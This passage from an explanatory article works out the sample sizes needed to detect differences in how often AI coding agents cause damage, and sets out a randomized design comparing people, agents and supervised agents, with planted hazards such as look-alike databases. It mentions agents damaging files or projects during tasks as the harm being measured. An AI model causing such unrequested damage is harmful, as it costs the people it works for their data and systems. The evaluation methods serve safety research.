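Providers can run tests of this size, but most outside researchers can't. Anthropic's study of users' expertise covered about 400,000 sessions, more than twice the total of 188,000 needed for the first row. The shared-log study by Tang and colleagues had 20,574 sessions. If those had been randomly assigned in equal numbers to the two settings in the first row, the test would have had only about a 15% chance of detecting the difference.

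These numbers hold only if sessions are independent and researchers classify every harm correctly. A vendor would probably assign a setting to each user rather than each session, and some users have more accidents than others. With 20 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.01 between sessions by the same person, the required number of sessions would rise by 19%, from 94,000 to about 112,000. Classification errors could raise it much more. If a model detected 80% of harmful sessions and wrongly flagged one harmless session in 1,000, and nobody checked its flags, each group would need about 510,000 sessions.

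A natural experiment needs more data than a randomized one because many sessions don't change mode. Detecting the hypothetical fall from 20 to 15 harms per 100,000 sessions would take about 1.1 million sessions each before and after the switch. If a vendor could randomly assign the mode and harms fell from 20 to 10, it would need about 235,000 sessions in each group.

### The missing comparison with people

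Even with millions of sessions, a vendor couldn't tell from its agent logs whether people would have done less damage than the agent did. Session logs cover only work done with an agent, and the AI Incident Database covers only events that implicate an AI system, so neither would include a developer deleting the wrong folder by hand. The study with paid testers doesn't answer the question either, because it compared how people and an automated check reviewed commands, and didn't compare people and agents doing the work themselves.

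To compare people and agents fairly, researchers would have to assign the same tasks at random to people working alone, agents working alone and people supervising an agent. Each would start from an identical copy of a project. Researchers would then compare every file and setting with its original state, so that they searched equally hard for damage in all three groups. They would also need a definition of harm that applied to all three, such as any damaging change that the task didn't require. Asking participants to report their own accidents wouldn't be enough, since a person may quietly repair a mistake that would have appeared in the transcript if an agent had made it.

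Outside researchers could make this affordable by planting hazards, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. For example, a test database could have almost the same name as the real one, or a folder marked for deletion could contain a link to live files. If one group caused damage in 20% of tasks and another in 10%, about 200 tasks in each group would be enough to detect the difference. This would show which group handles those hazards better, but not how often the hazards occur in ordinary work.

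The comparison also depends on how much work people would do without agents. Suppose a company's developers, working without agents, complete 5,000 tasks a year and cause one serious loss. With agents, the company completes 15,000 tasks a year and averages one serious loss per 10,000. The risk per task has halved, but the company now expects 1.5 serious losses a year instead of one.
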